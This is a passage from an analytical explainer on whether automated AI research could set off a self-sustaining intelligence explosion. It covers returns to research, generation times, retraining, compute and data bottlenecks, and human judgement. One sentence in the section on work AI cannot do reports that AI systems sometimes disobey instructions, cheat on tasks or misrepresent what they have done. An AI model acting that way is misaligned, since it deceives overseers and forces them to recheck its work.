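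Jones's equation may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists developed it for inputs and outputs that grow by a few per cent a year, but automated research could expand the workforce by orders of magnitude. In the equation, unlimited labour produces unlimited progress at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of the best AI researcher could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

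These estimates make self-sustaining acceleration after full automation plausible but don't show that it is likely. The evidence for an *r* above 1 comes mostly from paper counts, and it disappears if a fixed supply of chips limits research as much as Ho and Whitfill's adjustment implies.

### How fast and how far progress could go

If *r* stays above 1 and nothing else slows progress, it could speed up a great deal within a few years. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would reach ten times its original pace in about a year and a half. Progress that once took a year would then take about five weeks.

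But a λ of 1.40 is strange, because it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate work, which would put λ below 1, and in Ord's account of the model λ cannot exceed 1. The doubling time is also at the short end of current estimates. If efficiency only triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it takes 7.6 months to double. The table keeps *r* at Chan and colleagues' average of about 1.39 and changes only these two assumptions.

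| λ | Rise in efficiency before the pace is ten times faster | Time if the first doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if it takes 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | about 370-fold | 17 months | 29 months |
| 1.0 | about 3,900-fold | 23 months | 39 months |
| 0.5 | about 15 million-fold | 44 months | 74 months |

The pace rises tenfold in every case, but the increase takes anywhere from a year and a half to six years. So the time available to respond to an intelligence explosion depends heavily on λ, which is hard to estimate even with good data.

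The second column matters because algorithms cannot become more efficient forever. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran many simulations with inputs drawn randomly from wide ranges. They assumed that, once AI can do all AI research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a millionfold to ten-quadrillionfold). They equate this with 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since chips and algorithms together have raised the effective computing power for training about tenfold a year. At the low end of their range, a λ of 0.5 would mean that algorithms reached their limit before progress became ten times faster, while at the high end the limit would hardly matter.

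### Whether today's AI has reached the threshold

All these calculations assume that AI already does all of the research. To find out whether acceleration could sustain itself now, one has to know how much today's AI adds to research that still depends on people. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

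More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort makes algorithms more efficient again. Multiplying the strengths of these effects gives the further gain in efficiency that results from an initial one. If a 1 per cent gain leads to a further gain of more than 1 per cent, the acceleration sustains itself.

The first elasticity is *r*, measured for people, AI and experimental compute together. In the fully automated version of Jones's model, where AI labour is the only input that counts, each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort. The other two elasticities then multiply to 1, which leaves the familiar condition that *r* must exceed 1. As long as AI does only part of the research, the product of those two elasticities will usually be less than 1.

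Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They based the last elasticity on how models' ECI scores rise with training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining, middle elasticity, so they worked out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, the 4.5 ECI points from one doubling of efficiency must be enough to double research effort, which requires about 15 per cent more research productivity per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

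For comparison, they estimated how much uplift each point has added since early 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over that period would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

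On these figures, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.56. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would therefore raise research effort by only about 50%, but research effort would have to double for progress to keep accelerating.

Even 9 per cent may be too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their uplift. The survey also asked about people's own work, which is only one of the inputs to research. If labour counts for a third of research effort, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point. The engineers were also describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

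An average can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has probably become more valuable, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. So the average since early 2025 could be below 15 per cent while the newest models are already above it.

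The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate of uplift, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, and the table shows the threshold each would give if their other figures stayed the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Extra productivity needed per ECI point |
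|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Main training run, at the largest scale | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Main training run | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, even the average of 9 per cent would be enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. How fast research effort is growing is just as uncertain, because AI companies don't publish how they split their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher.

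Their calculation is still the most direct test available, and it suggests that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. But using another plausible figure for one input reverses the result, so the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is not a reliable safety margin.

### The same threshold as a reproduction number

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will spread by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. Suppose an AI system becomes slightly better at research than it would otherwise have been. If the number is above 1, this small lead grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the lead shrinks. The formula is:

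reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of this benefit that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If a gain could raise productivity by 2 per cent, half of that benefit reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 0.8 per cent harder, the number is 2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1.25.

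Burtsev notes that this is closely related to the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. It also agrees with Jones's model. If AI does all of the research and the whole benefit gets through, *a* is λ and σ is β when progress is measured in percentage terms, so the reproduction number is *r*.

An AI system that is brilliant at research might still do little to speed up the next generation. If its code waits weeks for review or its best ideas never reach a training run, χ is low and the feedback loop is weak. χ can still be high in a laboratory full of people if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently.

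Rapid progress is also poor evidence that the number is above 1. More money, staff or chips can speed up research without changing the number, just as C left the threshold unchanged in Jones's model. Progress can also look ordinary when the number is above 1, because growth just above the threshold is slow, as it was in the nuclear pile.

The acceleration need not last. Burtsev supposes that each approach to AI has a limit and that progress gets harder as researchers near it. Under these assumptions, the reproduction number rises above 1 as AI becomes useful and falls back below it as good ideas run out. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration.

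He simulated several versions of this, choosing values to show the range of possible outcomes. Without any feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and a much more capable system 72 years after that. With weak feedback that never crosses the threshold, the first takes about 21 years and the second another 53. With the strongest feedback he tried, the gap between them is less than six months. Nobody has measured the quantities behind these simulations, so the dates are not forecasts. The simulations still show that AI can save decades of work without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

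Burtsev's model also covers several developers who learn from one another. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, since 0.7 is less than 1, but together they can, because each improvement leads to 1.1 times as much in total. A laboratory that measured only its own feedback loop could therefore find it well below the threshold while the industry was above it.

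## How the time between generations limits the pace

In Jones's equation, a better algorithm speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a developer must first build the improvement into a new system and put that system to work, so the gains come in steps. In August 2026, Ord argued that the length of these steps largely determines how explosive the feedback loop can become.

He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so the sound gets louder each time around. If the two are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, and the volume rises in steps too short to matter. A smooth equation describes this well, but it describes AI research less well because one round can take months or years.

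### Generation time, doubling time and release dates

The generation time is how long one full round of the loop takes. It differs from the doubling time of capability, which also depends on how much each round adds, and from the interval between a company's product releases, which depends partly on what the company chooses to sell and when.

Suppose a developer takes six months to produce each successor, and each successor is 20 per cent more capable than the last. The generation time is six months, but capability takes about 23 months to double. If the developer sells each model in three versions, it can release a product every two months, but each generation still takes six months.

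A falling doubling time might look like a sure sign of a coming singularity, but capability can double faster and faster while the generation time stays the same. Suppose capability starts at 1, each generation takes a year, and each adds an amount equal to the square of the capability it started with. A smooth equation with the same rule reaches infinity after exactly one year. In yearly steps, this happens instead:

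| Years elapsed | Capability | Doubling time during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

The doubling time falls towards zero and capability soon becomes enormous, but capability remains finite after any number of years.

### What a singularity requires

Ord calls the length of the nth generation Tₙ and the improvement it brings ΔAₙ. He proves that capability passes every finite level before a fixed date if and only if two conditions hold:

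- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … converges, meaning that the total time approaches a finite limit however many generations there are.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … diverges to infinity, meaning that the total improvement eventually passes any number.

He calls these the *Zeno condition* and the *boundlessness condition*. The first is named after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how infinitely many steps could fit into a finite time.

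If the total time across all generations has no limit, only a finite number of them can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the total improvement has a limit, even infinitely many generations can't exceed it. If the total time is limited but the total improvement isn't, infinitely many generations finish by a fixed date, and capability passes any given level before then.

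Generations of 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on meet the Zeno condition, because all of them together take only 12 months. Progress would then run away even if each generation added only the same small amount as the one before. But the tenth generation would have to take less than nine hours and the twentieth about 30 seconds, including any training and testing.

If every generation takes the same amount of time, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time (a singularity), however large the gains. With a 20 per cent gain per generation, capability multiplies each year by 1.44 if generations take six months, by about 8.9 if they take one month, and by about 13,000 if they take one week. All three are exponential growth. If the percentage gain keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential, but there is still no singularity.

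The time between generations can shrink towards zero without capability becoming infinite at any date. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The first 83 generations take about five years and the first 12,000 or so take ten, but the total time grows without limit. If each generation were 20 per cent more capable than the last, capability would outgrow any exponential but remain finite.

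In the usual smooth equations, where the rate of improvement depends on a power of capability, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. This no longer happens when each step takes at least some minimum time, so Ord treats faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

Researchers in real laboratories look for the next improvement while the current model is still training, so their work doesn't proceed in separate steps. Ord models this with a smooth equation in which today's rate of progress depends on how capable AI was some months ago. If that delay is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential but cannot reach a singularity. Overlapping work therefore doesn't remove the limit as long as improvements take some minimum time to affect further progress.

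The theorem classifies curves by where they end up, which can be a poor guide to how alarming they are. Ord gives two extreme cases. In the first, generations shrink as 1/n and each multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the second, they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth generation adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at a capability of 1 and the first generation takes a year, then after 25 months the first has reached a number 620 digits long, while the second has reached about 3 and is still nearly a century from its singularity. Ord also notes that merely running the usual course of progress ten times faster would bring a decade's advances every year.

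How much Ord's theorem tells us also depends on the measure of capability used. Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale, but if a measure has a singularity, so does its logarithm, because both grow without limit. Some measures can become infinite while a model's abilities are still limited. If a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

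### Early models with shrinking generations

Ord recounts a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which each round of progress takes less time than the last. It is based on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Suppose AI does all the work needed to keep Moore's law going, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and all the doublings together take four years.

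Hans Moravec, a roboticist, improved the model in 1999 and 2003 by showing that the total time can be finite even if computing speed doesn't double with each generation. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time grows without limit. The dividing line between these outcomes is a speedup slightly greater than n, roughly n × log n × log log n and so on.

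These models include a real generation time, so Ord's criticism of smooth equations doesn't apply to them. But they leave out the rising research effort and the slow factories that have held back the feedback loop in chips.

### Whether every successor must be retrained

Improving AI software doesn't require building factories, but it does require training runs. If every successor needs months of training from scratch, faster research might do little to bring it forward. Eth and Davidson considered using AI to speed up training as one way around this. Davidson tested the objection about retraining with rough calculations in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

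He divided each generation into research and retraining. On his central estimate, once AI has taken over the research, software must double in efficiency about five times before research runs twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the training run must also take half as long. The developer can halve it by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, rather than a better model with the same computing power. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

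In Jones's equation, the number of doublings needed to double the pace of research is 1/(λ − β). Retraining adds one to that number, which slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. The proportional increase is larger when the acceleration would otherwise have been steep. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, the number rises by nearly 40 per cent, from about 2.6 to 3.6. If one doubling would have been enough without retraining, two are needed with it.

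Davidson also simulated a more abrupt start, in which a developer has just trained an AI that can do all AI research and algorithms are already doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times the pace when he wrote. In the runs with retraining, half of the computing goes to research and half to training. The table shows how long capability takes to reach infinity in his model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Retraining, if the first run took 30 days | Retraining, if it took 100 days |
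|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, a far larger delay than the 20 per cent in the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, whereas in the simulation the last training run still took a month or more, even though research is already ten times faster. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden takeoff than to a gradual one.

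The simulation trains one model continuously, so each improvement starts helping at once, which makes runaway progress easier. If training instead happened in separate runs of some minimum length, Ord's theorem implies that capability would never reach infinity. To halve the length of a run, developers must spread the work efficiently over the available chips, and Davidson warns that retraining could cause much longer delays if they can't.

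So far, developers have mostly used better algorithms to make better models, and training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better algorithms and chips.

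The same reasoning suggests that faster progress would make runs shorter. Suppose a run must finish by a certain date and can use only the technology available when it starts. If L is its length and g is the combined rate at which algorithms and hardware improve, the run is worth most when:

L = 1/g

Epoch AI puts the yearly gain at threefold from algorithms and 1.35-fold from hardware. Together these make the growth rate, g, about 1.4 a year, continuously compounded, and the best length for a training run, L, about 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month. Developers would therefore have good reason to shorten their runs during an acceleration, as Davidson's simpler calculation assumes.

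Improving one model repeatedly could also avoid most retraining. Chan and colleagues mention post-training and more efficient training as possible ways around long runs, but say it is unclear how much either can help. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can all take effect without a new training run.

### Fast loops and slow loops

AI research contains many feedback loops, which run at different speeds. An agent can rewrite its own prompts and tools in seconds, while designing a better way to train the next model takes months. Ord's example of a loop that takes decades is developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest patterns on today's chips.

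Ord doubts that the fastest loop will take over, even though it can go round millions of times while the others go round once, because the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research. If an agent keeps redesigning its own tools while its weights stay the same, it will probably find some improvements and then run out. Suppose it does this once a minute and gains 8 points, then 4, then 2, and so on. After five minutes it will have 15.5 of the possible 16 points, and another million rounds can add at most half a point.

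Progress in a slower loop can make further gains possible in a faster one. For example, a new model may be able to use tools that would have been useless to its predecessor, so a round of quick gains can follow each training run. But if those gains run out within days, the long-run pace still depends on how often a new model arrives.

As with partly automated research, the steps that don't speed up limit the pace. If each generation takes six months, half for research and half for training, making the research a hundred times faster only shortens the total to a little over three months.

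Testing can add to the delay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark developed with METR in which models work on their own for weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch. If a developer needed a test like this to tell whether a successor was better, each generation could take weeks longer, though faster models would finish the test sooner. Pausing for safety review would lengthen the cycle further.

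### When generations stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a plausible intelligence explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generations reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a much faster machine pace.
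4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

For example, suppose each generation improves capability by 20 per cent. The first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If this continued forever, capability would grow without limit within 60 months. But if no generation can take less than a month, they reach that floor after about 50 months, when capability is 22 times its starting level. From then on, capability grows about 8.9-fold a year.

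The floor removes the singularity, but society would still face very fast change. At 60 months, when the version without a floor reaches infinity, capability with the floor is about 137 times its starting level, compared with only about six times if the generations had not shortened at all. Two years later, if nothing else has stopped the growth, capability with the floor is about 11,000 times its starting level.

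The last phase could begin early or late. An intelligence explosion might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks long before any limit on intelligence itself. Ord warns against assuming that it would produce a perfectly rational or all-knowing system, or that every explosion would end at the same level. In some cases improvements might run out before generations reach their minimum length, leaving little or no machine-paced phase.

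During the second phase, it would be hard to tell whether a singularity was coming, because growth can keep speeding up without leading to one. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless one already knows the form of the equation. He considers measurements of *r* above or below its threshold useful but limited evidence. Another kind of evidence is how far and how fast the time between generations can still shrink.

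### How long generations take now

Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for post-training with checkable problems. For now, outsiders have only partial evidence. Chan and colleagues say a training run can take three months or more. A generation that includes such a run must take at least that long, plus the time for any research and testing that doesn't overlap with it. In March 2025, Davidson estimated the gap between frontier models at one to two years, but he used release dates, and the time between releases can differ a great deal from the generation time.

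Record-setting models sometimes follow each other much faster. In Epoch AI's data on its capabilities index, the ECI, OpenAI's o1-mini came out in September 2024, o1 in December and o3 the following April. These dates alone don't show that the loop was completed every three or four months. We would also need to know how much each model helped to build the next, and when it started helping.

Turnover across the whole industry is faster still. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the leader on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, but no later model led for much more than three months.

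A typical leading model holds its lead for seven weeks, which is shorter than a three-month training run, so it could hardly have planned and trained its replacement from scratch in that time. A simpler explanation for the short leads is that several companies are taking turns. If four developers each needed 28 weeks to produce a new model and released them at evenly spaced times, the lead could change every seven weeks, even though each company's generation time would still be at least 28 weeks. A model may also have played no part in building the rival model that overtakes it.

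Frequent changes of leader do not mean large improvements either. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the reasoning abilities introduced that month. At 14 points a year, the best score rises by an average of just under two points in seven weeks, which is less than the uncertainty in many individual scores. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 in March 2025, scoring 144.6 against 142.7, but the 90 per cent confidence intervals for the two models overlap. The steady rise in points also shows no sign of the rising growth rate in Ord's second phase, though another scale might show one.

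## What automated researchers cannot supply by themselves

Faster generations would not help much if AI researchers ran short of something else they needed. Labour is unlikely to run short. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research for about what today's systems cost to run, one frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ. But the AI researchers would still need chips for experiments and training runs, training data, and people to do whatever AI cannot.

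### Chips for experiments

A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiments at the same time. How much this slows research depends on whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements.

Suppose a laboratory's researchers come up with 100 ideas a month, and its chips can test 100. AI then makes the research staff ten times as large, and they come up with 1,000. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without testing it, the laboratory still tests 100 and learns no more than before. In that case, labour and compute are perfect complements. But if the extra researchers can pick out the 100 most promising ideas, or design experiments that each answer several questions, they substitute labour for compute.

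Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. Inputs are complements if the elasticity is below 1, perfect complements if it is 0, and substitutes if it is above 1. The table applies the standard formula to a laboratory where labour and chips start out equally important and the number of chips stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
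|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, more labour cannot raise research effort above a fixed ceiling. At 0.5, the ceiling in this example is twice the original effort, but it would be ten times the original if chips had started with a tenth of the weight. There is no ceiling when the elasticity is 1 or above.

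Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for software progress on a fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress runs away under the usual condition that *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

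They then estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between computing and wages from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages took a smaller share of spending, as happens when two inputs are substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

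Whitfill and Wu also measured the number of experiments instead of computing power. They assumed that a useful experiment has to grow in step with the largest training runs, so the number a company can run depends on the ratio of its research compute to its training compute. Because training runs grew so fast, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages even though chips were getting cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers do when they can't replace the more expensive input. This time the estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, so the result amounts to zero, or perfect complements.

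Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration on a fixed supply of chips works only if experiments don't have to grow. Otherwise, better algorithms increase the demands of the frontier model and the experiments together, so the number of experiments stays the same.

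Neither estimate is strong enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how a company split its computing, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, even though they wanted to measure that number's effect. The ratio also conflicts with the estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute on experiments that year. The results would be the same with a different constant ratio, but not if the ratio had shifted over the decade.

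The evidence for substitution is also less solid than it looks from the 2.58 estimate. The estimate drops to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, it dropped to 0.89, slightly below 1, which would make the inputs complements.

The most promising way around a shortage of experimental compute is to predict the results of large runs from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A single improvement in prediction would only raise the limit that compute places on progress. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep improving their predictions as models grew. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but that other small experiments may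 reveal little about frontier models.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. They also suggest a cheaper method, asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### Chips for training runs

Even a good idea may help little without a large enough training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model, one or several at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

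Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. A later correction to how developers divide computing between bigger models and more data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

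*Algorithmic progress in language models* had treated gains of this kind as negligible. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries is a few discoveries whose benefits increase as training runs grow. In their example, a series of modern Transformers uses the same algorithms but ever more computing. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 per cent every year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no progress.

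If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers would keep the gains they already have, but larger runs would no longer add to the trend. This is why Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of *r* may be too high if the supply of chips is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the developer gets more chips. Ten times the chips would raise T to 1,000, and with an A of 1,000, capability would reach 1,000,000.

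Some argue that developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to get larger. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that use it better, as academic laboratories already do on their small budgets. This is plausible, but there is no record of how fast a frontier developer would progress with a fixed supply.

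A shortage of training chips could also make good ideas harder to recognise, because a method that helps a large model may do nothing for a small one, or even make it worse. In the history Gundlach and colleagues examine, early advice on how to divide computing between model size and data was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. Yet they detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by modern standards, by measuring how the advantage changed with size. However, they already knew which design had won.

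The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation from tiny models and is sensitive to small errors in the trend. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so it cannot show whether later progress depends as much on scale.

### Data

More chips and better algorithms might not help if models had nothing new to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. On this view, models have improved largely because developers filter internet text more carefully and spend heavily on material for post-training. If so, a better training algorithm would do little to make up for a lack of better data.

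Millidge's claim looks too strong for the text used in the main training run, at least up to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they report a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. One newer dataset reportedly gave a tenfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold gain is about a ninth of the total 22,000-fold improvement, and a tenfold gain is less than a quarter. These figures leave out post-training, where data may matter much more.

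The supply of ordinary data is a separate problem. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Expert demonstrations may also stop being enough, because people will struggle to demonstrate how to do things better than people can.

Models can produce some of their own training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times while a computer checks the answers, and then learn from the attempts that worked. The checking is essential because a model trained on its own unchecked answers could learn its own mistakes. This method works fairly well for AI research, since an agent can change some training code and measure whether the model learns faster. It is harder to use in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

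Cunningham and colleagues expect better filtering of internet text to give a one-time boost, whereas AI might help produce post-training data indefinitely, for instance by designing new practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Data is therefore less of an obstacle to AI that improves AI than to AI that is good at everything.

### Work that AI cannot do

A small share of slow human work can hold back a project even when AI does everything else very fast. Many researchers expect judgement to be the last of this work that AI takes over. It includes deciding which question deserves a month of computing, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Cunningham and colleagues cite a review of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

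Research judgement may be easier to automate than people often assume. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But the comparison provides little evidence about how well AI systems choose projects, which is harder to test than how well they choose the next step in an existing one.

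More ordinary work, such as checking and debugging, may slow progress instead. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to check their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. If every AI project needs an hour of a person's attention, the number of people available limits the number of projects, however cheap AI labour becomes.

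The obstacle would matter less if AI kept taking over the remaining tasks. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold it back. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that better technology lets the same chips supply more AI labour and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

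Adding AI labour alone cannot raise the limit on how fast research can go, but reducing the share of research done by humans does. If research always needs the same mix of tasks, halving that share doubles the limit.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also found in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that explosive growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Whether automation will advance that fast is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say there is no data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress.

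### Better at improving AI than at anything else

Even if nothing blocks the feedback loop, the acceleration could be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this by splitting AI's abilities into *narrow capabilities*, which help to improve algorithms, and *broad capabilities*, which matter for the rest of the economy.

The feedback loop depends only on narrow capabilities, so it can sustain acceleration even if AI gets no better at running a hospital. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must keep adding enough to them.

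Suppose efficiency takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on. Suppose also that the first doubling adds 20 points to some measure of broad capability, the next adds 10, and the next 5. Broad capability then rises at a steady 20 points a year. After 24 months, efficiency has become infinite in the model, but broad capability has risen by only 40 points.

The actual outcome could be milder, because the easiest abilities to train are those a computer can check. Better training code is easy to recognise, unlike good management or teaching. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming. It could settle long-standing mathematical problems and help find new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progressed slowly.

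The gap might not last, because a system that is good only at improving AI could discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either discovery could help with work for which data is scarce. Slow progress in broad capabilities up to that point would then be a poor guide to later progress.

### Improving only one part of the process

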